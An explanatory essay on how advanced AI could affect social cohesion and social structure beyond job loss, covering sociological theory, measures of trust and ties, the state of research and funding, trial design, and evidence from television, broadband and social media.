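# How advanced AI could change social cohesion and social structure, beyond job loss

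## What holds a society together, and how is it measured?

Social cohesion is how far the members of a society have ties to one another, trust one another and their institutions, and work toward common goals. Social structure is the lasting pattern of positions and relations among them, including classes, ranks, families, organisations, and who depends on whom. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change both. Public debate about AI and society is mostly about jobs, but people also use AI to write to each other, to answer questions they once asked a colleague, and for company. These habits could change how people deal with one another even if nobody lost a job.

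Researchers have argued for decades over how to define social cohesion. Most now agree that it comes in degrees and that it is a property of groups, so a person can be trusting or sociable but not cohesive. They disagree more about whether equality is part of it. It seems better to leave equality out of the definition, because otherwise researchers can no longer ask whether inequality weakens cohesion.

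Caste societies show that cohesion can change while structure stays the same. Birth fixes each person's rank and occupation, which makes the structure extremely rigid. Yet in *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that such a system can run without force as long as people accept it. Conflict begins when the lower ranks stop accepting their role and seek positions that custom or law closes to them. Cohesion is then lost, even though the structure has not yet changed. Durkheim thought caste works while it roughly matches inherited talent, which is hard to believe today, and he conceded that heredity never sorts people with much precision. The example holds without that explanation, since religion or habit can also lead people to accept caste, and it shows that cohesion is not always desirable.

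### Likeness and mutual dependence

Durkheim wanted to know what holds a large society together once its members no longer share one religion and one way of life. He thought solidarity had two sources.

One thing that holds a society together is likeness. People who hold the same beliefs and react to the same offences feel part of one group, and this bond is strongest where individuals differ least. Durkheim called the shared beliefs and sentiments the collective conscience. He called the bond "mechanical" solidarity, comparing individuals to the molecules of a lifeless object, which move only together.

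The other source is the division of labour. People who specialise can no longer make most of what they need, so they rely on one another. Durkheim called this bond "organic" solidarity because the parts of such a society resemble the organs of a body. It grows as people become more different. He thought it extended beyond commerce, and his first illustration was friendship, in which friends take on different roles, such as giving advice, taking it, urging on or consoling.

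Durkheim also held that dependence binds people more tightly than likeness. Where everyone is alike, he argued, each member has within himself everything that social life consists of and can take it elsewhere. He cited reports of peoples who left one chief for another whenever they pleased. Specialists cannot leave so easily because they depend on others' work. Durkheim borrowed an example from the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who wrote that if the county of Middlesex were cut off from the districts around it, its business would stop within days for lack of materials.

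Durkheim's evidence for this was ingenious but rather thin. He thought nobody could observe or measure solidarity directly, so he used law as a visible sign of it. He reasoned that rules that punish reflect shared sentiments, while rules that only put things right, such as contract law, reflect cooperation between people with different functions. He then compared legal codes and found that the share of rules without punishment grew over time. It was 25 of 293 articles in the Salic law of the Franks and 98 of 311 in the later law of the Burgundians, and the two kinds of rule had almost equal weight in the still later law of the Visigoths. But, as Durkheim admitted, unwritten custom governs much cooperation and leaves no trace in a legal code. His picture of early societies also relied on travellers' reports and skull measurements that no scholar would accept now.

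Better evidence that mutual dependence can keep the peace comes from India. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the political economist Saumitra Jha studied towns that had been medieval ports. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, the pilgrimage to Mecca and the markets around it gave Muslim traders an advantage in Indian Ocean shipping that Hindus could neither seize nor copy, so each group in the ports supplied something the other lacked. Jha found that between 1850 and 1950 these towns were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns, even though they were poorer and more mixed, and Europeans had broken the Muslim hold on the trade two centuries earlier. To check whether the traders had simply settled in places that were already tolerant, Jha looked at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline happened to give them a sheltered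 harbour, and found a similar reduction in violence.

Dependence was not enough, because the groups also needed a way to share the gains. Competition among the many Muslims who could enter the trade helped by holding prices down. In medieval towns away from the sea, where one group could copy the other's skills and Hindu and Muslim craftsmen were more likely to compete for the same patrons, skilled crafts left a legacy of more violence.

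Durkheim wrote that the division of labour fails to produce solidarity when no settled rules govern the relations between specialists, a state he called anomie. He thought it also fails when force or inherited advantage keeps people out of work that would suit them.

If machines did most of the work, people would depend on the machines and on whoever owned and ran them for food, medicine and legal advice, but the owners would need little from them in return. Durkheim wrote about machines replacing men and expected employers and workers to reach a new balance in time, but the factories of his day still needed workers. Machines that could do nearly everything would remove that need. Societies would then have to rely more on likeness between people to hold them together, though they have much less of it than they once did.

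Things may not go so simply, for two reasons. Friends and spouses, Durkheim's first examples, depend on each other for things that people may still want from other people. And in Jha's ports, peace outlasted the trade that produced it because the towns had built lasting guilds, charities and habits of joint business. This is only slightly reassuring, because those institutions had most of a millennium to grow, freedom from riots is only one part of cohesion, and AI makes skills easy to copy. Jha found that exchange may fail to protect anyone when skills are easy to copy.

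### Social capital and trust

Social capital means the networks, norms and trust that let people cooperate. Sociologists distinguish between bonding and bridging ties. Bonding ties join people who are alike, such as relatives, close friends or members of one congregation. Bridging ties join people of different classes, ethnicities or beliefs. A village whose residents would all lend a neighbour money but never speak to the next village has plenty of bonding capital and hardly any bridging capital.

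Social ties also vary in strength. Weak ties are those between acquaintances, such as colleagues on different floors or parents who meet at the school gate. They give little comfort in a crisis, but they are a good source of news because acquaintances tend to know things that a person's close friends don't. Weak ties very often begin when someone needs a small favour or a piece of information, and an AI assistant can meet that kind of need quite well.

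Trust similarly divides into generalized trust, which is trust in people one does not know, and institutional trust, which is trust in bodies such as courts, parliaments, the police and the press. A citizen may distrust all politicians and still leave a bicycle unlocked, while a citizen of a well-run police state may trust the government but not strangers. AI could plausibly affect the two separately. Forged voices and messages would first affect trust in strangers, while a government office's use of machines to decide claims would affect trust in that office.

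### The standard measures

Every measure of these things is still, like Durkheim's law codes, an outward sign of something that nobody can observe directly.

Researchers usually measure generalized trust by asking a single survey question, whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. Survey organisations have asked it in many countries for decades, so it yields long data series. But respondents decide for themselves who "most people" are, and one may think of the neighbours while another thinks of the whole country. Being careful is also not quite the opposite of trusting. Someone who has learned to check whether a caller's voice is real may answer "careful" without thinking any worse of people than before.

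Time-use diaries measure social contact. Respondents write down what they did through a day, interval by interval, and often who was with them. This is much more reliable than asking people how sociable they are, and it can show a slow decline in, say, hours spent with friends. But diaries don't measure the quality of that time, and they may put an evening of conversation with a chatbot in the same category as any other time spent alone on a computer.

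Membership of associations is the oldest measure of social capital. Researchers count how many people belong to groups such as unions, churches and sports clubs, on the theory that people who organise things together learn to trust each other. The count includes members who pay their dues but never attend a meeting, and it misses informal groups, such as neighbours who look after each other's children.

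Network data measure social ties more directly. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital I*, used records of 21 billion Facebook friendships to measure social capital across the United States. To measure friendship between classes, they took the people in the lower half of the socioeconomic scale in each postcode area, worked out what share of their friends came from the upper half, and divided the average by 50 percent. If 30 percent of the friends come from the upper half, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means that poorer residents have no friends from the upper half, and a score of 1 means that they draw their friends equally from both halves. *Economic connectivity and clustering*, a study of maternal and infant health that reuses the data, reports that they cover 72.2 million users aged 25 to 44. It calls these cross-class friendships bonding ties, whereas most researchers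 would call them bridging ties, so the meaning of these terms needs checking in each paper.

No survey could match the scale of Facebook friendship data. But a Facebook friendship lasts until somebody deletes it, which people seldom do, so two old schoolmates who have not spoken in ten years count the same as two friends who had lunch yesterday. If AI led people to see less of each other, this kind of data might not show it for years.

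The classic tool for measuring social structure is the mobility table. Its rows are parents' classes or occupations, its columns are those of their grown children, and each cell counts the families with that combination. In a perfectly closed caste society, every family would fall on the diagonal, where parents and children hold the same position. The method is slow because researchers must wait for the children to grow up and settle into careers. It also assumes that occupation is a good guide to a person's place in society. If income and standing came to depend mainly on owning machines or on a government payment, a table of occupations would no longer show where people stood.

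Some researchers combine dozens of indicators into one cohesion score per country. This makes countries easy to rank, but the score can stay level while trust falls and volunteering rises. A technology that has several effects at once may produce such offsetting changes.

### What an unemployment study counts

An unemployment study counts people who have no job, could start one, and have recently looked for one. The unemployment rate is their share of everyone who is working or looking for work. It excludes people who have given up looking, as well as children, students and pensioners who don't want a job.

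These people can still gain or lose friends, trust and standing, and so can people who keep their jobs. Suppose ten accountants in an office each get an AI assistant, and the firm dismisses no one and leaves pay unchanged. A trainee who used to ask a colleague how to treat a doubtful invoice now asks the assistant and gets a faster, possibly better answer. The colleague is interrupted less, but she loses some of her standing as the person who knows. A year later the two may barely know each other, or they may have used the time saved to have lunch together. An unemployment study would show ten people in work either way.

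The figures also leave out how organisations and people deal with each other. An employer who can no longer tell a sincere application from a generated one may rely on personal recommendations instead, which would favour well-connected applicants even if the unemployment rate stayed the same. When somebody loses a job, the statistics record the lost job but not the routine, companionship and status that came with it.

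### Present AI and artificial general intelligence

In these arguments, "AI" can mean either the technology now in use or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The technology now in use consists of assistants, which answer questions and hold conversations, and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. The gap between current AI and AGI has narrowed quickly, but people still do most of the work in most occupations.

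Researchers can measure the effects only of present AI, and these may not carry over to AGI. People who take part in chatbot studies today live in a society that runs on human labour, where employers need them, governments need their taxes, and their neighbours have jobs. If a study finds that chatbots leave friendships intact, that finding applies to friendships under these conditions, much of which AGI could remove. Current studies could also overstate the harm from AGI, since harms caused by clumsy early products or people's inexperience with them might fade as the products improve and people gain experience.

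The same technology can also have a different effect when everyone uses it (its society-wide effect) than when only one person does. For example, a single job applicant with an AI-written cover letter has an advantage over the others, but that advantage disappears once every applicant has one and the employer stops reading the letters.

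## How much research exists, and of what kind?

Apart from work on unemployment, there is little in-depth research on how AGI would affect social coherence (much the same as social cohesion), according to *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*. The document is a study proposal from The Millennium Project, a non-profit think tank in Washington that has collected expert opinion about the future since 1996. The study would set out ways AGI might change cohesion and social structure, describe alternative futures up to 2035, and evaluate what governments, companies, universities and others could do.

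The think tank's two earlier studies, each three years long, give a fair idea of what to expect. For a study of work and technology up to 2050, it wrote three scenarios, held 29 national workshops and asked a global panel to assess 90 proposed actions. For a study of how to govern AGI, it put 22 questions to 55 AI experts, with money from the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. It then ran a Delphi survey, in which respondents can see each other's answers and revise their own. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) reports that 335 people from 65 countries took part. This method organises informed opinion well, but it doesn't produce measurements. If the new study follows the same pattern, much of the gap will remain.

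People who propose a study have a reason to find a gap, and the proposal describes no systematic search of the literature. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a similar impression, though. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they call the effects of widely available AGI on many parts of society "currently poorly understood". Their subject was technical progress, so they did not search the literature on these effects either. Counting the published work is a better way to test whether the gap exists.

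### A large literature with few measurements

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) has the best count. The researchers searched three large collections of academic papers for work published between 2010 and the end of 2024, followed up citations, and kept 1,291 of the 6,655 records they found. Of these, 523 were about the environment and 768 about human well-being. They divided well-being into eight topics, including health, employment, inequality and social cohesion, and found that social cohesion had recently become the most common topic.

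This seems to contradict the Millennium Project, but 64 percent of the cohesion studies were conceptual, such as ethical analyses, policy analyses or reviews of other papers, and contained no new data. The share for well-being research as a whole was 54 percent. Luna Carmeno and colleagues conclude that empirical evidence on cohesion is scarce, particularly on the long-term effect on social relationships.

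They also recorded whether each study took a mainly positive or negative view of AI's effects, and 51 percent of the cohesion studies were negative. An essay that predicts harm counts the same as an experiment that finds it, so this figure reflects the outlook of the people who write about the subject and is very weak evidence of what AI has done to cohesion.

The category is also very broad. It includes surveillance, misinformation and the concentration of power as well as the weakening of trust and community bonds. Papers on police use of facial recognition, faked videos in elections and how few firms can afford to train large models would all count as research on social cohesion. Each of these subjects could affect trust, but readers would learn little from the papers about whether neighbours will still help each other. The broad category inflates the number of studies and probably also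 the share that are negative, since few papers about surveillance are positive.

The search could also have missed relevant work. In the largest database, papers had to contain a term for AI close to a word such as "impact" and a word such as "health", "job", "equality" or "society". The search terms did not include "trust", "cohesion" or "loneliness", so the search could easily have missed a paper about chatbots and loneliness unless another paper's citations led to it. Searching for "impact" also probably favours essays, because people who write about "the impact of AI on health" tend to discuss the whole subject, while doctors who test a particular tool use the tool's name. This might explain why 66 percent of the health studies were conceptual, even though medicine runs more trials than almost any other field.

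So nobody knows how many studies deal with social ties and trust in the narrower sense. The review also didn't sort studies by kind of AI, so it can't show how many concern AGI. The Millennium Project's statement still seems roughly right if "in-depth" means careful measurement or a worked-out model. Academics have written a great deal about AI and cohesion, so the statement would be wrong if it meant that they had ignored the subject.

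### Experts, polls and research agendas

Much of what people cite about AI's future social effects is expert opinion. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States regularly collects such opinions in what it calls canvassings. For the latest, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) asked more than 4,000 experts how well people would cope with a much larger role for AI. Only 386 answered any of the questions, and 251 gave a written answer to the open one. Of those who responded, 45 percent thought people would be only a little resilient or not at all. Many of those who wrote answers expected AI companions to erode social skills, empathy and patience.

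These essays are a useful source of hypotheses. Researchers could, for example, test whether people who talk to a chatbot every day become less patient with their friends. But the percentages don't even show what experts in general believe, because the sample was not random, fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more willing to reply. The topic of resilience may also have led respondents to think about threats.

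Different collections of expert opinion are also not fully independent. Paul Saffo, who predicted in the Elon canvassing that AI would end solitude, sits on the board of the Millennium Project (The Millennium Project, 2026, press release). Its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, contributed to an earlier round of Elon essays (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Essays Part II*). If the Millennium Project's new study reaches the same conclusions as the Elon reports, this may be partly because some of the same people wrote both. The use of language models could be another source of agreement. Of the 197 essayists who told Anderson and Rainie whether they had used one to write their essay, 26 percent said they had, mostly for a small part of the work.

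Other studies are polls of the public. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a survey of US adults in which 69 percent said AI would weaken the bonds between people, including 33 percent who thought it would do so a lot. Given two opposing statements, 64 percent agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 percent agreed that it would free them to find greater purpose.

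These answers measure expectations, and neither the public nor the experts can observe the future. A person may also expect bonds in general to weaken while her own friendships are going well. Expectations are still worth tracking because they can affect behaviour. For example, someone who thinks everyone else will soon prefer chatbots may put less effort into keeping friends. But to find out whether bonds have weakened, researchers need evidence such as time-use diaries, repeated over several years.

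Research agendas show which questions researchers consider open, but they contain no findings. The most relevant is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a list of possible research projects that follows up a paper of the same name. The paper's hypothesis is that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation.

Some of the projects are historical. One would examine how the British aristocracy lost power with fairly little bloodshed, and another how Norway avoided becoming a state that lives off its oil. Historical research can cover longer periods than experiments can, as Jha's study of Indian ports did, but no past society had machines that could do nearly everything. Other projects would look for measurable signs that people are losing influence, though some of the most important changes may be difficult to measure, and governments might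 not want to publish figures that show their citizens losing power. Others would build formal models that, unlike many existing ones, don't take property rights for granted.

The list also includes an estimate that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. A mature field would have very few such projects left.

### Models, simulations and trials

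A formal model describes a social process in equations. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026), for instance, treats the trust of each person in a social network as a quantity that changes over time, links it to public controversy, and derives a condition under which the system recovers from a shock. To build such a model, researchers have to state exactly how they think trust breaks down, and they can discover that a plausible story needs an implausible assumption. But whether a real country meets the condition depends on facts such as how much trust a scandal destroys and how quickly trust returns, and researchers can't get those from the equations.

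Simulations replace some of the equations with artificial people. Researchers can now let hundreds of AI agents interact and see which habits and ideas spread among them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a research programme that would combine models and simulations of mixed human and AI societies with experiments and real data. Simulations are attractive because researchers can run the same society a hundred times and change one rule, which nobody can do with a real country.

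AI agents in social simulations learned how people behave from text, almost all of which comes from societies that ran on human labour. If a simulated village keeps its friendships after all the jobs disappear, this may only reflect descriptions of villages in the training text. The agents may also run on the same model, which would make them more alike than real villagers and might make agreement too easy. Simulations seem most useful for finding possibilities that nobody had thought of, and for studying groups of AI agents themselves.

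Randomized trials are the best way to establish cause and effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in the trial was assigned to use a chatbot, so it compares ways of using one and can't show what would have happened without one.

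*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is a registered trial that makes this comparison. One group has daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days while the other carries on as usual, and the researchers measure real-life contact and how lonely people feel. A trial like this can answer a narrow question fairly reliably, but the answer may not hold for a whole society or over ten years.

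### Who pays for the research

AI companies are among the largest funders in 2026, but they mostly pay for research on the economy. In July, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, committed $200 million to outside research (Anthropic, *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, 2026). The agenda's five priorities are workplaces, retraining, income support, ways to give workers a share in AI's gains, and public investment. Family stability and civic participation appear only in a list of outcomes that long-running income experiments might measure. In April, Google's charitable arm announced another $15 million for research on work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and security and governance (Johnson, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, 2026).

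Some of the companies' own researchers come closer to the subject. In an agenda for its research institute, Anthropic (2026) asks what happens to a population's beliefs when much of it consults the same few models. It also asks how AI changes behaviour, and where people would find meaning if paid work became less central to their lives. These are good questions, but the company decides which to pursue, and some possible answers would be bad for its business.

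The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team for societal resilience. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team began with four risks: overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on AI, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. Only emotional dependence has much to do with personal ties. The team chose risks that could cause serious harm and were feasible to track. This is a sensible rule for a small team, but it makes slow, diffuse changes, such as a gradual loss of acquaintances, less likely to be chosen.

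AISI's outside grants are small. *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting critical infrastructure and social systems. The European Union also funds some work, including the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues.

Charitable foundations have promised more money. Ten of them launched Humanity AI, an initiative that is to spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the first awards, many of which went to organisations that work on policy, journalism or education. Another $3 million supports a programme that brings people together in libraries to discuss how their communities could influence AI. Such meetings might do more for cohesion than a study would, but they don't measure whether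 AI is weakening it.

None of these programmes makes social cohesion a priority in its own right. There is clearly enough money for a large study, but so far the funders have mostly focused on other questions.

### Why the question is hard

Companies hold much of the data, so more money would not solve everything. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed nearly 40 million interactions with ChatGPT for two studies, including the trial by Fang and colleagues. Outside researchers can't do this without the company's permission. AISI says it lacks reliable data on how people use advanced AI and with what effect, and Anthropic lists as an open question how people outside the companies could study real use. Even full access would leave a gap, because a company can see what users type but not whether they then spend time with friends.

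The effects may also be slow. A person might stop asking colleagues for help within a week of getting an AI assistant, but it could take years before she has noticeably fewer acquaintances as a result. A month-long trial can't detect that loss, and it could also make the harm look worse than it is if people who lose one kind of contact eventually find another.

AI assistants also change while researchers are studying them. Suppose a five-year study finds that its users have become lonelier. In that time the assistant might have gained a voice, a memory and the ability to act on its own, and the researchers could hardly tell which of these mattered. They could instead give everybody a fixed version, but by the end they would be studying a product that nobody else used. Reviews can also fall behind. The database searches by Luna Carmeno and colleagues ended in December 2024, before the trials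 described here had appeared. Anthropic wants its grantees to share early results because it thinks AI could change society faster than the usual cycle of funding and publication.

Researchers also have difficulty finding people unaffected by AI. In the 2026 Elon poll, 65 percent of US adults had used a language model in the past week. The other 35 percent are a poor comparison group because they were less likely to be young or employed, and age and employment may affect people's social lives regardless of AI use. They also receive messages that AI helped to write, apply to employers who use it, and have friends who ask a chatbot for advice instead of asking them.

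This last difficulty also affects trials, because contact takes two people. In an invented example, two friends, Ruth and Tom, meet on any evening when both are free. Without AI, each would be free on 60 percent of evenings, but with it, each spends some evenings talking to a chatbot and is free on only 50 percent. If their free evenings fall independently, the chance that they meet on a given evening is the product of their two percentages, which is 36 percent without AI and 25 percent with it.

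| Who gives up AI | Ruth is free | Tom is free | Meetings in 100 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Only Ruth | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| Everybody | 60% | 60% | 36 |

If a trial pays only Ruth to give up AI, she gains 5 meetings, but she would gain 11 if everybody gave it up. The trial therefore misses more than half of the society-wide effect, even if it is run correctly. The trial in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has this limitation because it assigned individual users to stop using AI while their friends could continue.

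Tom also gains 5 meetings, even though he still uses AI. If he were in the comparison group of the same trial, the researchers would see the same gain in both groups and conclude that giving up AI had no effect. This is unlikely when researchers recruit strangers from across a country, but it could easily happen within a school or an office.

A trial can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose ten trainees share one experienced colleague, who has time to answer 20 questions a week. With AI assistants, each trainee asks her one question a week. If one trainee gives up the assistant for a trial, that trainee asks five questions and gets them all answered, so the trial measures a gain of four conversations. If all ten gave it up, they would ask 50 questions, but the colleague could still answer only 20, so each trainee would average two conversations, a gain of one. The trial overstates the effect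 fourfold because its one participant didn't have to compete with the others for the colleague's time.

Researchers could tell which error is larger by assigning whole offices, schools or towns to use AI or do without it, and comparing the groups. They would need many groups because people in the same town influence one another, so a trial with 40 towns of 1,000 people each is statistically closer to 40 observations than to 40,000. The trial would still miss some effects, since a town that gives up AI still deals with national employers, courts and media that use it. It would also be expensive, but Anthropic's fund expects most of its projects to cost between $5 million and $30 million, and it accepts proposals outside its five priorities.

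## What did television, the internet and social media do to social ties?

Television and broadband reached communities unevenly, for reasons unrelated to how sociable the residents were. Mountains blocked the television signal to some villages, and long copper wires slowed the internet on some streets. Researchers who used these differences found that people with better access took less part in clubs and associations. The evidence on friendship, trust and political division is more mixed. Nobody has yet tested AI in a similar way, by giving it to some towns and withholding it from others.

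### Clubs and associations

Javanese villages are a good place to look for such an effect because they have so many organised groups. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, surveyed more than 600 villages in 2003 and 2004 and found an average of 179 groups in each, or one for every 15 adults. They included religious study groups, savings clubs and teams of volunteers who maintained public works. Olken compared villages in the same district that received different numbers of television channels, mainly because of the terrain. After dropping two unusual areas, he found no other clear differences between the villages, such as in how many mosques they had before private television arrived.

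For each extra channel, villagers spent about 14 more minutes a day watching television or listening to the radio, their village had about 7 percent fewer groups, and adults went to about 11 percent fewer meetings. Savings clubs, school committees and neighbourhood associations all declined, while religious groups hardly changed.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Fourteen extra minutes of television a day comes to about 21 hours over three months. The average adult went to about 11 meetings in that period, so an 11 percent fall is little more than one meeting. People could have watched nearly all the extra television and still gone to that meeting. Perhaps television mattered more because it made an evening at home more attractive.

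Olken also compared rural areas across Indonesia before and after private channels began to spread in 1993. Each new channel lowered the chance that a person had taken part in any group in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points. This confirms the first result less firmly than it seems to, because Olken had to rely on village heads' reports of which channels their village could receive. In the Javanese villages, such reports predicted neither how much television people watched nor how many groups there were. The reports are probably a poor measure of reception, but the national result depends on them.

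The British evidence relies on a telephone network laid out in the 1930s. The length of the copper wire between a house and its telephone exchange didn't affect calls, but decades later it greatly affected broadband, because a digital signal weakens along the wire. *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) used repeated surveys of the same people between 1997 and 2017 to compare how participation changed near the exchanges and further away once broadband took off in 2005. Before then, distance from the exchange had made no difference to the trend in participation.

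People who lived 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange became 4.7 percent less likely to take part in any organisation. About 28 in 100 people took part in one, so participation fell by roughly 1.3 people in every 100. Participation in voluntary service groups fell by about 10 percent, and in political parties by 19 percent, though fewer than 3 in 100 people were involved in a party to begin with. There was no clear change in participation in professional associations, which people join for their careers.

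Living 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange raised the share of people who reported having broadband at home by only about one percentage point, which is less than the fall in participation. On these figures, newly connected people can't account for the whole effect. Either faster connections changed the habits of people who were already online, or something else about living near an exchange mattered. However, Geraci and colleagues warn that many respondents didn't know whether their connection counted as broadband, so the true difference in access may have been larger.

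The British result also doesn't hold everywhere. In parts of East Germany, the state telephone company had installed glass fibre that was incompatible with the usual broadband technology. Bauernschuster and colleagues (2014) compared these areas with others that had fast internet, and found no significant effect on volunteering or political engagement. Geraci and colleagues suggest that Germans were already more active in civic life and used the internet more to follow public affairs and keep in touch, while the British used it more for shopping and games. That is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't establish it.

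### Friends, neighbours and trust

People who go to fewer meetings don't necessarily have fewer friends. Geraci and colleagues found no clear change in how often people met friends or talked to neighbours. But their data on friendship end in 2008, before most British adults had joined a social network.

In Java, visits between friends and neighbours seem to have fallen along with the meetings, although the fall was not statistically significant in every analysis. It was largest for visits to and from households without a television. Olken suggests that owners with more channels stopped visiting neighbours who had no television. If so, people lost company because of a technology they didn't own, an effect that would not have shown up in a trial that paid one household to switch off its television.

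Television also seems to have affected trust. About 25 percent of the Javanese villagers said that people in general could be trusted, and each extra channel lowered that share by about 4 percentage points. An extra channel also lowered trust in people from the same village by about 5 points, but hardly changed trust in people from the same neighbourhood. Geraci and colleagues found no significant effect of broadband on trust in Britain. The Javanese data can't show whether the programmes lowered trust or people trusted one another less because they met less often.

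Many social scientists expect places with weaker social ties to be worse governed. Olken could test this unusually well because every village in his survey was building a road with public money, and the builders had to account for their spending at open meetings. Each extra television channel reduced attendance by about 3 percent, but as many people spoke, and they were no less likely to bring up corruption. Independent engineers estimated what each road had actually cost, and on average about a quarter of the reported spending was unaccounted for. The missing share was no higher in villages with better reception, and possibly lower.

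Attendance fell more among officials and other local leaders than among ordinary villagers, which may be why oversight didn't suffer. But this evidence covers only one kind of project in one period. Weaker associations might hurt a village more during a flood or a land dispute than when it builds a road.

### Social media and political division

For social media, the best evidence comes from deactivation experiments, which pay randomly chosen users to stay off a platform. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the United States. The researchers paid 27 percent of these users to stay off for the six weeks before the election and the rest for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Some of the researchers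 worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the company had no power to block the results.

People who left took less part in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. They were about as likely to vote as everyone else. Their opinions on issues such as immigration and policing didn't become measurably less partisan. Their preference for their own party's supporters and politicians over the other side's fell by about 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ), a change too small to distinguish from zero.

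The researchers describe these effects as close to zero, which is fair for the users themselves. But this kind of hostility between the parties has grown by only about 0.02 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the small fall were real, five weeks away would undo about a year and a half of that growth. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers before the 2018 midterm elections did find that leaving Facebook made people's opinions on issues less polarized by 0.10 standard deviations.

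*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), the latest paper from the 2020 experiment, reports that people felt slightly better without Facebook, by 0.06 standard deviations. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.04, which could be due to chance given how many outcomes the researchers tested. Averaged over both platforms, the gain is like 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

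The same paper includes phone-use data from participants who agreed to be tracked. People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. The experiment therefore mostly compares one app with another, and it provides little evidence on whether people would see more of their friends if they spent an extra hour offline. A person who gives up a chatbot might similarly turn to videos.

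Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, adds that quitting social media doesn't necessarily undo the effects of joining it. A teenager who has spent years comparing herself with people online may keep doing so after she closes her account. A trial of quitting would then find little benefit even if joining had done her lasting harm. Felton argues that these trials are therefore weak evidence against the idea that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, though he doesn't claim that it did. He recommends trials that assign whole groups, and thinks they could also be valuable for studying generative AI.

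*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that leaving a platform by yourself differs from leaving it with everyone else. People valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left, probably because after a ban their friends would also be looking for a new app.

Researchers who study many countries find larger political effects. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) collected 496 articles. In autocracies and young democracies, the articles often linked digital media to more political participation and better access to information. In established democracies, they more often linked it to lower political trust, more populism and more polarization. Stephan Lewandowsky,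 a co-author, went further in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism*, saying that social media use causes polarization and distrust of institutions in mature democracies.

That seems too strong. Many studies only report correlations, and people who already distrust the government may spend more time on political content. But the American experiment doesn't prove the opposite, since by 2020 social media had been part of American politics for more than a decade. Matthew Gentzkow, who helped lead the experiment, thinks the platforms may have added to polarization in earlier years, according to *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

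### How long industrial society took to form new ties

Television and broadband changed how people spent their evenings, but industrialization is a better guide to what AGI might do because it changed where people lived, whom they worked for and who helped them when they fell ill.

Britain industrialized first. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and by 1851 about half the population lived in towns. A farm labourer who fell ill could usually turn to neighbours and to the parish, which owed relief to those who legally belonged there. A mill worker who had moved to a town might fall ill among strangers, and the town could send her back to her old parish if she asked for help. Some old ties survived, because relatives often moved to the same streets and found each other work.

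Workers and governments were slow to build new institutions. Friendly societies, whose members paid in small sums and drew money when they were sick, existed before the factories, and Parliament gave them legal recognition in 1793. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799, lifted the ban in 1824 and gave them secure legal status only in 1871. School attendance became compulsory throughout England and Wales in 1880, more than a century after Arkwright's mill opened, and national sickness insurance followed in 1911.

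This history shows that a society can form new ties after losing old ones, but not that new ties form by themselves. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, when it had hardly any factories, so mass schooling was a political choice and not simply a product of industry. Unions won concessions because strikes cost employers money, and workers would lose that power if machines could do their work. Historians also can't separate the effects of industry from those of war, religious revival or the spread of the vote. The recent decline of manufacturing towns is a closer parallel for job loss itself.

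### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

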